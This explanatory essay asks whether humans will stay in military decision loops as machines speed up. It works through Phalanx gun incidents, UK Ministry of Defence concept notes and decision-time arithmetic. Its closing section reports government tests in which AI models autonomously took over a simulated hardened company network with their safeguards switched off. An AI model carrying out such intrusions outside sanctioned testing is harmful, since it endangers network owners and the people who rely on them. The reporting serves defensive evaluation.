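# Machine-speed competition and whether humans stay in military teams

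## What a human-machine team is and what it would mean for one to last

A human-machine team is a military unit or system in which people and automated systems share the work of sensing, deciding and acting. A warship's crew and its close-in gun are one example. Since 1980, American ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, to stop missiles and aircraft that get past all other defences. The US Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) states that the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets, and check whether it has killed them, without help. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds of shooting.

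On the night of 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Houthi forces in Yemen, according to CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the Middle East. A defence official in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) said the missile came within that distance before the ship's Phalanx gun stopped it. CNN's Brad Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that it was seconds from impact. Crews can set a Phalanx to wait for a sailor's order or to fire without one. The second setting is an example of delegation, which means letting a machine select and carry out an action without a person approving it.

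The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on robotics and artificial intelligence in British forces, treats teams that combine humans and machines well as central to future military advantage. But an opponent that delegates more to machines may act sooner, which may push everyone else to delegate more too. Whether teams can last under this pressure depends partly on what "last" means. The Phalanx gun is a useful case for working that out, because ships have been damaged both when it was on automatic and when it was off.

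### In, on and out of the loop

In *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, an essay that won a doctrine prize in 2024, US Air Force officer Ian Palmer describes the three usual positions for a person working with a machine. A person in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A person on the loop watches and can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. When people are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises. Not everyone uses the terms this way. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) give the person on the loop control only over the planning of the automation, which is much less than a veto.

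A Phalanx crew can take any of these positions with the same gun. A sailor who orders each engagement in manual mode is in the loop. A sailor who sits at the console in automatic mode, ready to stop the gun, is on the loop. If that sailor walks away, everyone is out of the loop.

Captains have reasons to switch a weapon between manual and automatic during a single patrol. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Captain Glenn Brindel of the frigate USS Stark said he normally kept his Phalanx gun on manual because on automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi fighter hit the Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. By Brindel's account, his sailors were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile exploded.

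Automatic mode can also cause accidents. On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun on automatic, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri, and one went through a guest berth without hurting anyone. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H*, an official account of friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War, places this during an attack by a real Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. If the second account is right, the incident began with a human mistake, and the Phalanx fired because it was set to automatic.

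A ship that spends its morning among civilian aircraft and its evening within range of hostile missiles therefore has good reason to use both settings on the same day. Variable autonomy allows this by letting operators raise or lower the degree of human control during an operation. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants it because operators' attention is limited. In 2016 trials by the ministry's research laboratory and the company QinetiQ, operators handled up to four or five systems at once and could cope as long as no single system needed their full concentration. Someone flying a drone through difficult terrain will neglect the others. The ministry wants operators to be able to leave machines on low-risk tasks and take back control when something needs judgement.

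Palmer would extend the idea from single weapons to a whole theatre of war. An air commander would choose a loop position for each kind of decision, announce it in written instructions or by voice, and change it whenever the threat changed. Cowen and Williams arrange the same positions as a progression. People stay in the loop during testing, training and early service, are then placed on the loop as a precaution, and perhaps eventually leave it, though Cowen and Williams openly worry about that last step. Much of the disagreement over whether teams will last is about whether the loop position is a setting, as Palmer treats it, or closer to a stage of development.

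### The decision cycle

The argument about speed is based on the decision cycle described by the American colonel John Boyd, which soldiers call the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A force observes by collecting information and orients by using experience and training to interpret it. It then chooses a response, carries it out and observes the result, which starts the next cycle. Tempo is how fast a force completes this cycle relative to its opponent.

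The Stark shows how a crew can lose time in the cycle. The times here come from the Navy's formal investigation, which the US Navy (2018) released with parts blacked out. The crew was observing well enough, since the ship's radar had picked up the Iraqi fighter by about 21:01, but it had trouble orienting. The officer running the watch assumed that the aircraft would fly past, and nobody in the control room noticed when it turned towards the ship at about 21:05. The officer saw the new course at about 21:07, sent for the captain and ordered radio warnings, but the pilot was already launching his first missile. It struck at about 21:09, and the Stark never fired a weapon.

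The investigators also disagreed with the captain about the gun. They found that nobody had switched it out of stand-by, even to manual. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50, and his post was still empty when the missiles came. So it would be wrong to blame the deaths on a choice of manual over automatic mode.

Machines now do some of the work at every step. They are strongest at observing. The UK Ministry of Defence expected them to dominate that step, because software can search for known targets, and for anything out of place, across more sensors than a staff could watch. Software can also fail in ways a person would not. In one experiment, changes to an image that were too slight for people to see led a program to label a panda a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. A machine can observe while people keep the decision. The Stark's Phalanx should have alerted the crew even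 on manual, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*.

People and machines share the work of orienting. Software filters and combines data that no headquarters staff could read in time. In 2018 the ministry judged machines poor at understanding context. It also saw a danger that an automated system reaching its limits may pass the problem to a person who has not been following it and has no time to catch up.

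A Phalanx on automatic already does the deciding for a narrow class of targets. The ministry expected machines to take over tactical decisions first in simple parts of the battlefield that hold only combatants, with people still watching for unintended behaviour. Acting has long been partly mechanical, but a single order can now cover more. The ministry's example is a drone told to go to a map square, look for enemy units there and otherwise stay silent, except to report its own condition every three days.

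A force can move through the cycle only as fast as its slowest step. In American air defence, Palmer writes, three separate human authorities must act before anyone shoots down a drone: one identifies it, one commits a weapon or aircraft against it and one permits the engagement. This works for one drone, but an enemy who sends many at once, in different places, can overload all three. Palmer concludes that people will be the limiting factor as long as they make the decisions.

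That seems right for a crowd of similar drones. It fits the Stark less well, because delegating the last step saves little time if the delay comes earlier. The ship's officers had about eight minutes from radar contact to impact, and misread what they saw for most of that time. Brindel said the rules in force at the time treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. Software following the same rules would have let the fighter come just as close, although a working gun on automatic might still have fired at the missiles.

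Machine speed is an extreme tempo at which no person can review each action before the machine takes it. The usual example is close-in defence against missiles, which leaves only a few seconds to respond.

### Speed, permission and complexity

A machine's speed, its complexity, and how much it may do without approval vary separately, but discussions of "autonomous weapons" tend to conflate them. A Phalanx has the same computer and fires as many rounds a minute on manual as on automatic, and the only difference is whether it may fire without approval.

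A landmine is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet nobody approves or supervises what it does once it is laid. The UK Ministry of Defence uses this example to show that people often call a device autonomous because it needs little human oversight, even if its workings are crude. A planning program in a headquarters, by contrast, may be very complex but only be allowed to display options. The surveillance drone that reports every three days is slow but has a great deal of freedom.

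The ministry's own definitions distinguish automated from autonomous systems differently. An automated system follows preset rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system works from a higher-level understanding of what its commander wants, and its individual actions may not be predictable. By these definitions, a landmine is only automated. The ministry could therefore state that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that Phalanx is "very highly automated". It concedes in its note that there is no agreed boundary between the two terms. Whether people stay in the decision depends much less on which term is used than on what the system is permitted to do without human approval.

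Keeping the three apart also narrows the objection about faster rivals. A force can speed up its sensors, data processing and missiles while a person still approves each shot. It can also give a crude machine full permission to act and gain very little. The objection depends on the claim that, beyond some point, a force can get faster only by dropping human approval.

### Stable, transitional or nominal

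A stable equilibrium, an idea strategists borrow from game theory, is a state in which no side gains by changing only its own choice, and to which the sides return after a small disturbance. Suppose two rivals both keep people in the decision. They are in equilibrium if neither would gain by being the only one to delegate to machines. The equilibrium is stable if it also survives minor shocks, such as a rumour that the other side has delegated decisions to a single system.

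That is still an easy test, because it assumes a rival who also holds back, and the objection is about a rival who doesn't. Teaming is stable in the more demanding sense if a side does best to keep its people in the decision even after a rival has removed its own. The benefit of keeping them must then outweigh the delay they add, whether because they catch errors and read situations better or because removing them would create legal and political problems. Teaming that passes only the easy test is much more fragile, since it lasts only while each side believes the other is holding back.

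Teaming is transitional if each gain in machine ability takes another decision away from humans, so that people stay in the team only to do what machines can't yet do. The British note allows for this possibility. It covers only narrow AI, or systems built for particular tasks, and says its conclusions will no longer be valid if machines come to match the human brain in all its abilities.

The Phalanx gun does not fit the transitional view well. It had an automatic mode by 1987, but a captain who knew this normally kept it on manual. The Navy first fitted the Block 1B version in 1999, and its control stations let operators see and identify a target before the gun engages, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. This upgrade made the gun more capable and gave its operators more to decide. But it also let the gun fire at helicopters and small boats, which are easier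 to confuse with harmless traffic than incoming missiles are, so the extra human check may reflect the new targets more than any general rule.

Humans can also make their decision earlier, instead of deciding on each action as it arises. A captain who switches to automatic no longer approves each shot, but has already approved a class of shots. This is pre-authorisation, meaning human approval given in advance for a class of actions within set limits of place, time and target. Palmer's commander, who chooses loop positions for a theatre, is even further from the individual engagement. The team seems to survive this change as long as the person setting the limits knows roughly what will happen within them and can change them in time to make a difference. If the limits exclude nothing, the arrangement has become full delegation.

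People may also stay in the team but decide nothing. This happens under nominal review, which is human approval that the rules require but that is too hurried, or too dependent on the machine, to change outcomes. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that this can happen when software filters the information until only one choice looks rational, leaving the operator with "the illusion of a human made decision". Cowen and Williams describe another route, in which operators come to trust the automation during long quiet periods and disregard evidence against it. For the purpose of judging whether teaming lasts, a military in this condition has already delegated its decisions to machines, even if its organisation chart still shows people in the loop.

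The answer can differ from task to task. Palmer would put people on the loop against a swarm of drones but keep them in the loop for strategic attacks, clandestine operations and high-value targets. The ministry gives an assault inside a town as an example of work that machines will be slow to take over, because a soldier there has to tell whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. A navy could well let its close-in guns fire without human approval for another forty years while its infantry still make that judgement themselves.

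## The argument that rivals will outpace teams, and what UK documents say

If a navy's guns and its infantry can keep different settings for decades, anyone who expects teams to disappear has to explain what would spread delegation from the guns to everything else. The usual explanation is competition with a faster rival. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Tempo wins engagements, so the side that completes its decision cycles faster usually beats the slower one.
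2. A human decision slows the cycle.
3. The person adds less to the result than the delay costs.
4. At least one serious rival will let its machines act without approval.
5. Everyone who might have to fight that rival must then delegate too, or expect to lose.

If all five claims are true, human-machine teams are a stage on the way to full delegation. But evidence could overturn any of them. The claim about tempo would fail if faster forces often lost, perhaps because they acted on a wrong picture of the battle. The claim about delay fails wherever something other than the person takes the most time. If a strike aircraft needs forty minutes to reach its target, an officer who takes one minute to approve the attack barely delays it, especially if she can decide while the aircraft is on its way. The claim about delay also fails where people can approve actions in advance and keep real control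 over what follows.

Experiments could overturn the claim about the person's contribution, but they would have to compare a team with the same machine working alone, under time pressure and against an opponent trying to deceive them. Showing that the machine beats an unaided person would prove very little.

The premise that rivals will delegate decisions to machines would fail if the rules and battlefield conduct of particular governments showed that they keep people in the decision for their own reasons, such as fear of losing control of their forces. Even if a rival did delegate, other countries would not need to follow if a slower force could protect itself by other means, such as hiding or fooling the faster side's software. Following would also be unwise if two sets of unsupervised machines were likely to start a war that neither government wanted.

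The harm from delay also depends on the opponent's speed. Suppose a sailor takes ten seconds to check a target before firing. If the attacker needs a minute between shots, the delay may do no harm, and the check will occasionally save a friendly aircraft. If the attacker's machines need only two seconds, the ship could come under fire several times before the sailor finishes. So a force could be right to keep people in the decision today but wrong to keep them there once a rival has removed its own people, and tests against slow opponents can't settle whether they should stay.

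### The parts of the argument in the 2018 note

*Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence joint concept note (JCN) mentioned earlier, contains most of this argument, but scattered across the document. In the foreword, the ministry's chief scientific adviser and the head of its concepts centre wrote that Britain was in a race with its adversaries and that the clock was ticking. They meant a race to combine people and machines well, not to remove the people.

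The UK Ministry of Defence expected military robots and AI to improve exponentially. It thought this made any timetable unreliable, so it described three overlapping phases. In the first, "augment", machines add a little to existing forces, people control most of them remotely, and software does narrow jobs such as recognising faces. In the second, "parallel", machines work alongside older equipment as its equals. In the third, "supersede", they become cheap and capable enough to make some existing equipment obsolete. The ministry's examples included unmanned combat aircraft operating "faster than human reaction speeds". It added that a program running on a $35 computer could already dominate American fighter pilots in simulated combat.

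The UK Ministry of Defence used "supersede" to describe what happens to equipment, not to forecast that people will leave the decision. Its example was the battleship. Between the world wars, navies almost tripled the size of their battleships and made them 50 per cent faster, but aircraft, which had started out as scouts for the battleships' guns, improved much more quickly. By 1941 aircraft carriers dominated war at sea. Pilots flew the aircraft and admirals chose where to send them, so battleships became obsolete without any decision passing to a machine.

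In another of the ministry's examples, swarms of drones and munitions could make tanks useless by destroying the tankers that fuel them. Here too, a person could approve each attack. The combat aircraft example supports the objection better, because nobody can approve each turn in a dogfight that is faster than human reactions. But someone could still decide whether the fight should start.

The UK Ministry of Defence came closest to making the whole argument when it discussed cyber attacks. The hardest kind to deal with is the advanced persistent threat, in which an attacker keeps searching a network for weaknesses and waits for its defenders to make a mistake. In 2018 this took a lot of skilled labour. The ministry expected software to take over much of the search and work faster than human-controlled defences could respond, so defenders would need adaptive AI of their own.

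The same reasoning may not carry over to other kinds of fighting. The UK Ministry of Defence thought AI would advance first in cyber operations because everything there is already in code and software on a network has few limits on power, bandwidth or how often it can repeat an action. A soldier in a town has none of those advantages. Letting software block intruders on one's own network is also less risky than letting it choose whom to shoot, although a mistake on a hospital's or power company's network could still kill people.

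The ministry also warned that automated systems can decide faster than people can monitor and restrain them, unless the people have machines to help. It cited the Flash Crash of May 2010, when, by its account, a small trader's algorithm set off a loop among banks' automated trading systems. The American stock market temporarily lost trillions of dollars in under 36 minutes. The example supports the objection in that human supervisors were too slow to prevent the crash, but it also shows what can happen when fast machines interact without them.

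The UK Ministry of Defence made a more cautious claim about speed than the objection that rivals will outpace teams requires. It thought faster decisions had often overcome greater numbers, and that the advantages of acting first with masses of robots might be considerable. But some of the advantage it described comes from starting early. A force that sets up its sensors before its opponent arrives can learn what normal activity looks like, and then notice the opponent as soon as it moves. A government could do that with a person approving every step. The ministry also pointed out that a force that finds a target quickly doesn't have to attack it at once, since it is often better to understand the enemy's network before exposing one's own forces.

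The 2018 note gives a second reason for delegation, which has little to do with speed. A remotely controlled machine needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The UK Ministry of Defence observed that a more automated machine relies less on this link and so copes better when it fails. Even a slow drone that loses contact with its operator over enemy territory must act alone, wait or go home. If jamming is common, forces may delegate to keep their machines useful, whether or not a rival has got faster.

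The need for trust works against the pressure to rely on machines. The UK Ministry of Defence expected forces to use machines only as far as they trusted them, and thought trust would depend on how well people understood a system, how predictable and familiar it was, and where they were using it. Older defence systems are fairly easy to trust because the same input produces the same behaviour. Much advanced AI is less predictable and can't explain its decisions, so the ministry expected limits on its use until there were ways to assure it.

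A rival's generals would face the same problem, although they might settle for less assurance. The ministry also thought the limits could loosen even without a rival, because people would get used to automation as it spread through civilian life. Some highly automated weapons might also follow the laws of war better than people do, which could make it hard for a state to justify not using them.

### The ministry's reply

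The UK Ministry of Defence accepted that speed would matter in tactical fighting, but expected the side that best combined human and machine decisions to be more likely to win than the side with the newest or most expensive algorithm. It reasoned that machines' actions "will still demand human oversight" even when the two sides' machines were trading rapid decisions. People would need to notice when the machines' interactions drifted away from what their commanders wanted, and to step in when a situation was beyond the machines. Its evidence for the advantage of human-machine teams included a 2005 chess tournament won by two amateurs working with three computers.

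This is a reply to the claim that the delay does more harm than the person does good. But oversight only puts people on the loop, so even if the reply is right, they would not approve each action in the fastest fights. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's own warning that machines can outrun the people monitoring them. Both can be true if other machines do some of the monitoring, or if people set narrow limits beforehand, but then the value of the team depends on how well those arrangements work. A force may also go without the oversight it needs, and an army that does so could suffer terrible accidents and still win the battle.

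The UK Ministry of Defence gave commanders a good deal of room to delegate to AI. It expected them to use AI wherever they judged that the advantages outweighed the risks and the law allowed it, and to use it more once fighting had begun. That seems realistic, but it means that pressure from a faster rival could lead commanders to delegate more without any change in policy. A commander who is losing will probably accept risks that looked unreasonable in peacetime.

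The ministry was firmer on how to design teams. It rejected automating whatever machines can do and leaving the rest to people, which is roughly what the transitional view predicts, because this was likely to produce systems that were cheap but less resilient and less effective. It preferred to start from what people and machines each do best, reasoning that machines handle ambiguity and new problems badly, and that complex automated systems tend to collapse when they fail instead of getting gradually worse.

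The UK Ministry of Defence also listed ways to fight a rival's machines without matching their speed. A defender can jam their control signals, attack their software or deceive their sensors. Experimenters had used stickers to make self-driving cars mistake one road sign for another, and an artist had designed a clothing pattern that made facial recognition cameras detect thousands of faces that weren't there. Such deception could be especially useful against a force that has no humans to notice it. Jamming is less promising against a force that has delegated heavily to machines, because the ministry expected more capable machines to depend less on continuous control.

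The note looks ahead to 2035, but its deductions lapse when, or if, the world approaches artificial general intelligence, a machine with all the abilities of a human brain. This condition is hard to apply because the world would be approaching such a machine some time before it exists, and nobody has the job of saying when. The UK Ministry of Defence says narrow AI needs modification before it can take on a different task. Large language models fit that description poorly because they can translate, summarise and write code without modification for each task, though this doesn't make them equal to a person at everything.

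The condition is not a prediction that people will leave the decision at that point. But the ministry's case for keeping them rests on their grasp of context and ability to adapt, which a general AI would match. A force might still keep people in the decision for legal or political reasons, rather than to get the best-performing team.

### Trust and autonomy in the later notes

In May 2024 the UK government released a concept information note by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle on how human-machine teams make decisions. It was one of five that the government published unedited as background to a later concept, so it is better read as Walker and Smeddle's thinking than as settled policy. They place decisions on a scale from a person alone to a machine alone, depending on factors such as the time available, the risk, the law and how far people trust the machine. They write that trust grows as machines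 prove accurate, "inevitably leading to increased autonomy".

On this account, even a country with no enemies would hand over more decisions as its machines improved, because its officers had got used to the machines being right. This argument for the transitional view is therefore separate from the one about rivals, and it would hold even if every rival kept people in the decision.

"Inevitably" is too strong. Walker and Smeddle then warn that trust is fragile, and that errors, bias or a failure to understand how a machine reached its decision can destroy it. If so, autonomy should fall as well as rise. A captain whose gun fires at the wrong thing can quickly switch it back to manual. Going back is harder if the errors are difficult to see, or if the crew has lost the skill to do the job by hand.

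Walker and Smeddle also explain why errors may be hard to see. Even the scientists who build a complex model can struggle to understand how it turns inputs into outputs, and AI systems that interact with the world and each other can behave in new and unpredictable ways. War makes this worse because conditions keep changing and an enemy may be feeding the system false data. A good record in exercises is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a force that delegates because of it may be trusting a machine it has never seen under attack.

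The concept itself appeared in September 2025. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) covers how commanders direct their forces, and it doesn't repeat the claim that autonomy must grow. The ministry says people must stay at the heart of command because they have judgement, maintain ethical boundaries and can carry on when technology fails. A headquarters that loses its software, for example, needs people who still know how to plan without it. This last reason is almost the reverse of the 2018 point about jamming, which was that a drone needs more autonomy when it loses its operator.

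The UK Ministry of Defence still wants to go much faster. It proposes a digital targeting web that would quickly link any sensor to any weapon, along with AI tools to help people make sense of information "at machine speeds", which here describes only how fast the software works. The ministry also wants AI to support decisions with a human in the loop. But a web that finds targets faster will presumably send more of them to the same officer, who will have less time for each unless something else changes.

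The wording is looser elsewhere in the 2025 concept, where the UK Ministry of Defence expects algorithms to replace some of the work of command staff entirely, with a person keeping "overall control and accountability". That phrase could describe a working team in which a person approves each attack, or a good deal of delegation, in which a person sets limits in the morning and reads a report at night.

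The 2025 concept's view of tempo further weakens the objection, since a force gains little from speed if it keeps repeating the wrong plan. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that the observe-orient-decide-act cycle suits situations in which cause and effect are fairly predictable. When they aren't, it recommends trying something small, watching what happens and building on whatever works, an approach it takes from a decision-making guide called the Cynefin framework. The ministry had already complained in *Future of Command and Control* (2017) that the stress on tempo in British doctrine often exhausted commanders and their staff, and did not suit the complex problems they were likely to meet.

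The objector can reply that trying things and watching the results is also a cycle, and a force that runs it faster may learn faster. The UK Ministry of Defence also accepts that in chaotic fighting there may be no time to deliberate, and commanders have to act first and learn afterwards. Its doubts about tempo apply best to campaigns and headquarters, and least to the few seconds in which a ship defends itself.

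Militaries can also speed up human decisions before giving them to a machine. The UK Ministry of Defence wants to give more authority to commanders close to the action, who it expects will decide faster and better because they know the situation. In 2017 it blamed the size of recent coalition headquarters for slowing down analysis and decisions. Some of the delay attributed to human judgement may come from involving too many people. If three officers must approve a shot, cutting the number to one could save a lot of time without delegating anything to a machine.

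### Less constrained rivals

These documents give little direct support to the premise that a rival will delegate. The closest is the 2017 note, since withdrawn, in which the UK Ministry of Defence urged the armed forces to take part in legal and ethical debates about automation, warning that potential adversaries might otherwise gain a considerable advantage. The note said Britain should avoid restrictions "which may not be applicable to our adversaries", especially armed groups that can buy civilian technology and turn it into weapons. The ministry was worried about legal limits that bind only one side. It did not claim that the other side would let its machines fire without approval, nor does that follow from its concern.

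By 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence seemed less worried about the law. It thought legal obligations and policies were unlikely to give an opponent a military advantage in the near term, though it wanted to keep the question open as targeting technology developed. It also noted that some Western companies had said publicly that they would not work for defence or security agencies, while some other states had given themselves a legal right to use their companies' expertise, technology and data. This difference might give a rival better machines sooner, but it does not show how much freedom the rival would give them.

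In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that some adversaries had invested heavily in networks for precision strikes, and that Britain had to improve its own networks to compete. It also wanted international agreements to discourage potential adversaries from turning readily available technology into weapons in unethical ways. It called leaving military decisions to autonomous systems alone "an unlikely (and unwanted) legal outcome". The ministry gave no sign that it expected rivals to abandon human approval, though it would have had good reason to say so if it did. It may have held that view but left it out of a public document.

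Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, discussed the competition on a panel in May 2020. The transcript is *Emerging Concepts in Joint Command and Control* (2020), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Work expected the systems that commanders use to have much more machine intelligence and autonomy, and said that the limits of human-machine collaboration still had to be worked out. He thought China and the United States were starting from roughly the same position. If so, planners in either country had reason to worry that the other might delegate to machines first.

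## Is there time for a person to decide?

A rival that delegates decisions to machines first gains an advantage only if human decisions take time that its opponents can't spare. Analysts can check this with a time budget, which starts with the time between the first warning and the last moment a response would still work, then subtracts the time needed for every step except the decision itself. The remainder is how long a person has to decide.

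### A missile coming over the horizon

Many anti-ship missiles fly just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for most of their flight. Engineers estimate the distance at which the radar can first see one with a simple formula:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The number 4.12 comes from the radius of the Earth, adjusted because air bends radar waves slightly downwards. With the radar at 30 metres and the missile at 5, the distance is 4.12 × (5.48 + 2.24), or about 32 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers this in about 106 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 35 seconds.

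The captain gets only part of that time. Suppose the radar and its software need 10 seconds to confirm and classify the contact, and the ship wants to stop the missile 10 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 800 metres a second and so takes 12.5 seconds to get there. A missile at 300 metres a second takes about 73 seconds to get from the horizon to that point, which leaves the captain about 50 seconds to decide. At 900 metres a second the missile takes 24 seconds, and the captain has less than two seconds. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by a factor of about thirty because the radar and the interceptor take as long as before.

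The captain could accept more risk and intercept the fast missile at 5 kilometres. That leaves about 13 seconds to decide, but if the interceptor misses, the missile hits the ship less than six seconds later. The navy could also give the crew more time by putting a radar on an aircraft. From 3,000 metres above the ship, the radar would pick up the same missile about 235 kilometres away, more than four minutes before impact even at 900 metres a second. The ship might be unable to shoot that far, but its crew could identify the contact before it crossed their own horizon.

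In early 2024, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS's *60 Minutes* that American captains in the Red Sea had about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile travelling at some 3,000 miles an hour, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said his ship could see such missiles one to two minutes out. By then, the Mason and three other American ships had shot down more than a dozen of them. Crews also often had only seconds to choose a weapon, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

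A few seconds can be enough time for a captain to give an order, but may not be enough to spot a mistake. In nine seconds, a captain can check whether a contact matches what the crew expects to see, but can't look into anything odd about it.

Crews can do some of this thinking beforehand. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that the Houthis would send a reconnaissance drone and attack five or ten minutes later, so the drone served as a warning. Cooper later described how sailors on another destroyer, the USS Stockdale, used analysis from a base ashore to adjust their radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before a Houthi attack, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). A crew that has prepared for hours may manage with fifteen seconds, even though the officers of the Stark misread the situation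 in 1987 with about eight minutes.

### How automatic defences split the decision

Close-in guns have even less time, since a missile at 300 metres a second covers its last nautical mile in about six seconds. On automatic, the Phalanx needs no help at any step, and the US Navy claimed in 2021 that no other close-in weapon in service could do this. The crew may make their only decision, to switch it to automatic, hours before a missile appears. The US Army also uses the gun on land against rockets, artillery and mortars, where RTX says the newer version's infrared sensor helps to identify and confirm incoming threats.

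For threats further out, American destroyers have Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its software tracks and ranks threats. The crew can set rules in advance for which ones it should engage and whether it must wait for an order. On the Mason, officers in the ship's combat information centre decide whether to fire. They may have to consider if the target is worth the missile. By early 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 of its Standard missiles in the Red Sea. They can cost $4 million each, and the Navy fired some at drones worth about $10,000. A captain with a minute to spare could leave a drone to the ship's guns, but would have a smaller margin if the guns failed.

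Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, uses software to predict where each rocket will land, so the defenders can ignore those heading for open ground. Even if a soldier approves every launch, the software has already selected the rockets the soldier needs to consider. Automation suits this task when there are only a few seconds to act, because predicting where a rocket will fall is a physics problem. Telling a hostile aircraft from a friendly one is harder, and American Patriot missiles shot down allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

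Cowen and Williams would base the operator's role on the time available. They prefer machines that need the operator's consent, because having to approve actions keeps people engaged. They would accept a machine that acts unless someone stops it, but only when almost no time is left. Under the budget above, the machine would need consent to fire at the slow missile but probably not at the fast one, although a ship could meet both in the same attack.

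### Why pressure grows as other steps get faster

Outside close defence, the person is rarely the slowest part of the decision cycle, at least until the other parts speed up. Suppose a cycle takes 60 minutes and a person spends 2 of them deciding. The decision takes up about 3 per cent of the time, so removing it would save very little. If software and faster communications cut the other 58 minutes to 1, the cycle takes 3 minutes and the same 2-minute decision takes up two thirds of it. A rival that removes the person can then complete three cycles in the time that those who keep the person need for one.

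If the person takes h minutes and the rest of the cycle takes m minutes, removing the person makes the cycle (h + m) ÷ m times as fast. For a two-minute decision, the cycle becomes 1.03 times as fast when the rest takes 58 minutes, 3 times as fast when it takes one minute, and 21 times as fast when it takes six seconds. The part of a job that nobody has sped up limits how fast the whole job can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

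A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, used this reasoning in 2026 to argue that a person at the "decide" step limits how fast the whole cycle can run. The contributor expected an adversary without that person to be faster by orders of magnitude. By the formula, though, a hundredfold advantage over a two-minute decision requires the rest of the cycle to take about 1.2 seconds, which is plausible for software on a network but not for anything that has to fly to a target.

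Some proposals to protect human judgement would add to the pressure. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose letting machines observe, orient and act at their own speed within limits that a commander sets. They would leave the decision to a person because they think delegating it would destroy accountability for the use of force. They accept that this has a disadvantage, but the disadvantage grows as their machines get faster.

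A better display could shorten the two minutes. Cowen and Williams describe an experimental display for ship-defence teams that listed completed, current and upcoming tasks, so operators no longer had to search through data to find out what needed doing. If a better display cut the decision from two minutes to 20 seconds, the person's share of the cycle time would fall from two thirds to a quarter.

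Automation can also overload people with decisions that are not individually urgent. An officer who needs two minutes for each target can examine at most 30 an hour. If the software finds 60 an hour, half will have to wait, or the officer will have to spend less time on each. A second officer would solve this problem as well as letting the software decide would, as long as the army can find one.

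### Cyber defence

The claim that people are too slow is most common in cyber defence, but the figures behind it measure several different things. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and two newer models have since beaten the faster trend.

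These results suggest that attackers can hand more and more work to models, but they don't show how quickly a model would attack. The tasks also cover only part of what a real attack involves, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to measure the newest models properly.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a later test in which two OpenAI models took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had given the network strong security and had not planted a way in. It had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median was 15.4 hours, against 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*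 (2026). A person who took two minutes to approve a countermeasure would use 0.2 per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra's median time.

Defenders would therefore have plenty of time if they noticed the attack early. The test can't show whether they would, because the network had automatic protection on its computers but no human or AI responders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and an error in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he urged organisations to deal with weaknesses in their systems within hours, not days.

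The greater pressure may come from the number of attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls an increase in their speed, scale and efficiency highly likely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost an attacker less than $17,000. If a hundred intrusions came at once, a team with 15.4 hours to deal with one would have about nine minutes for each.

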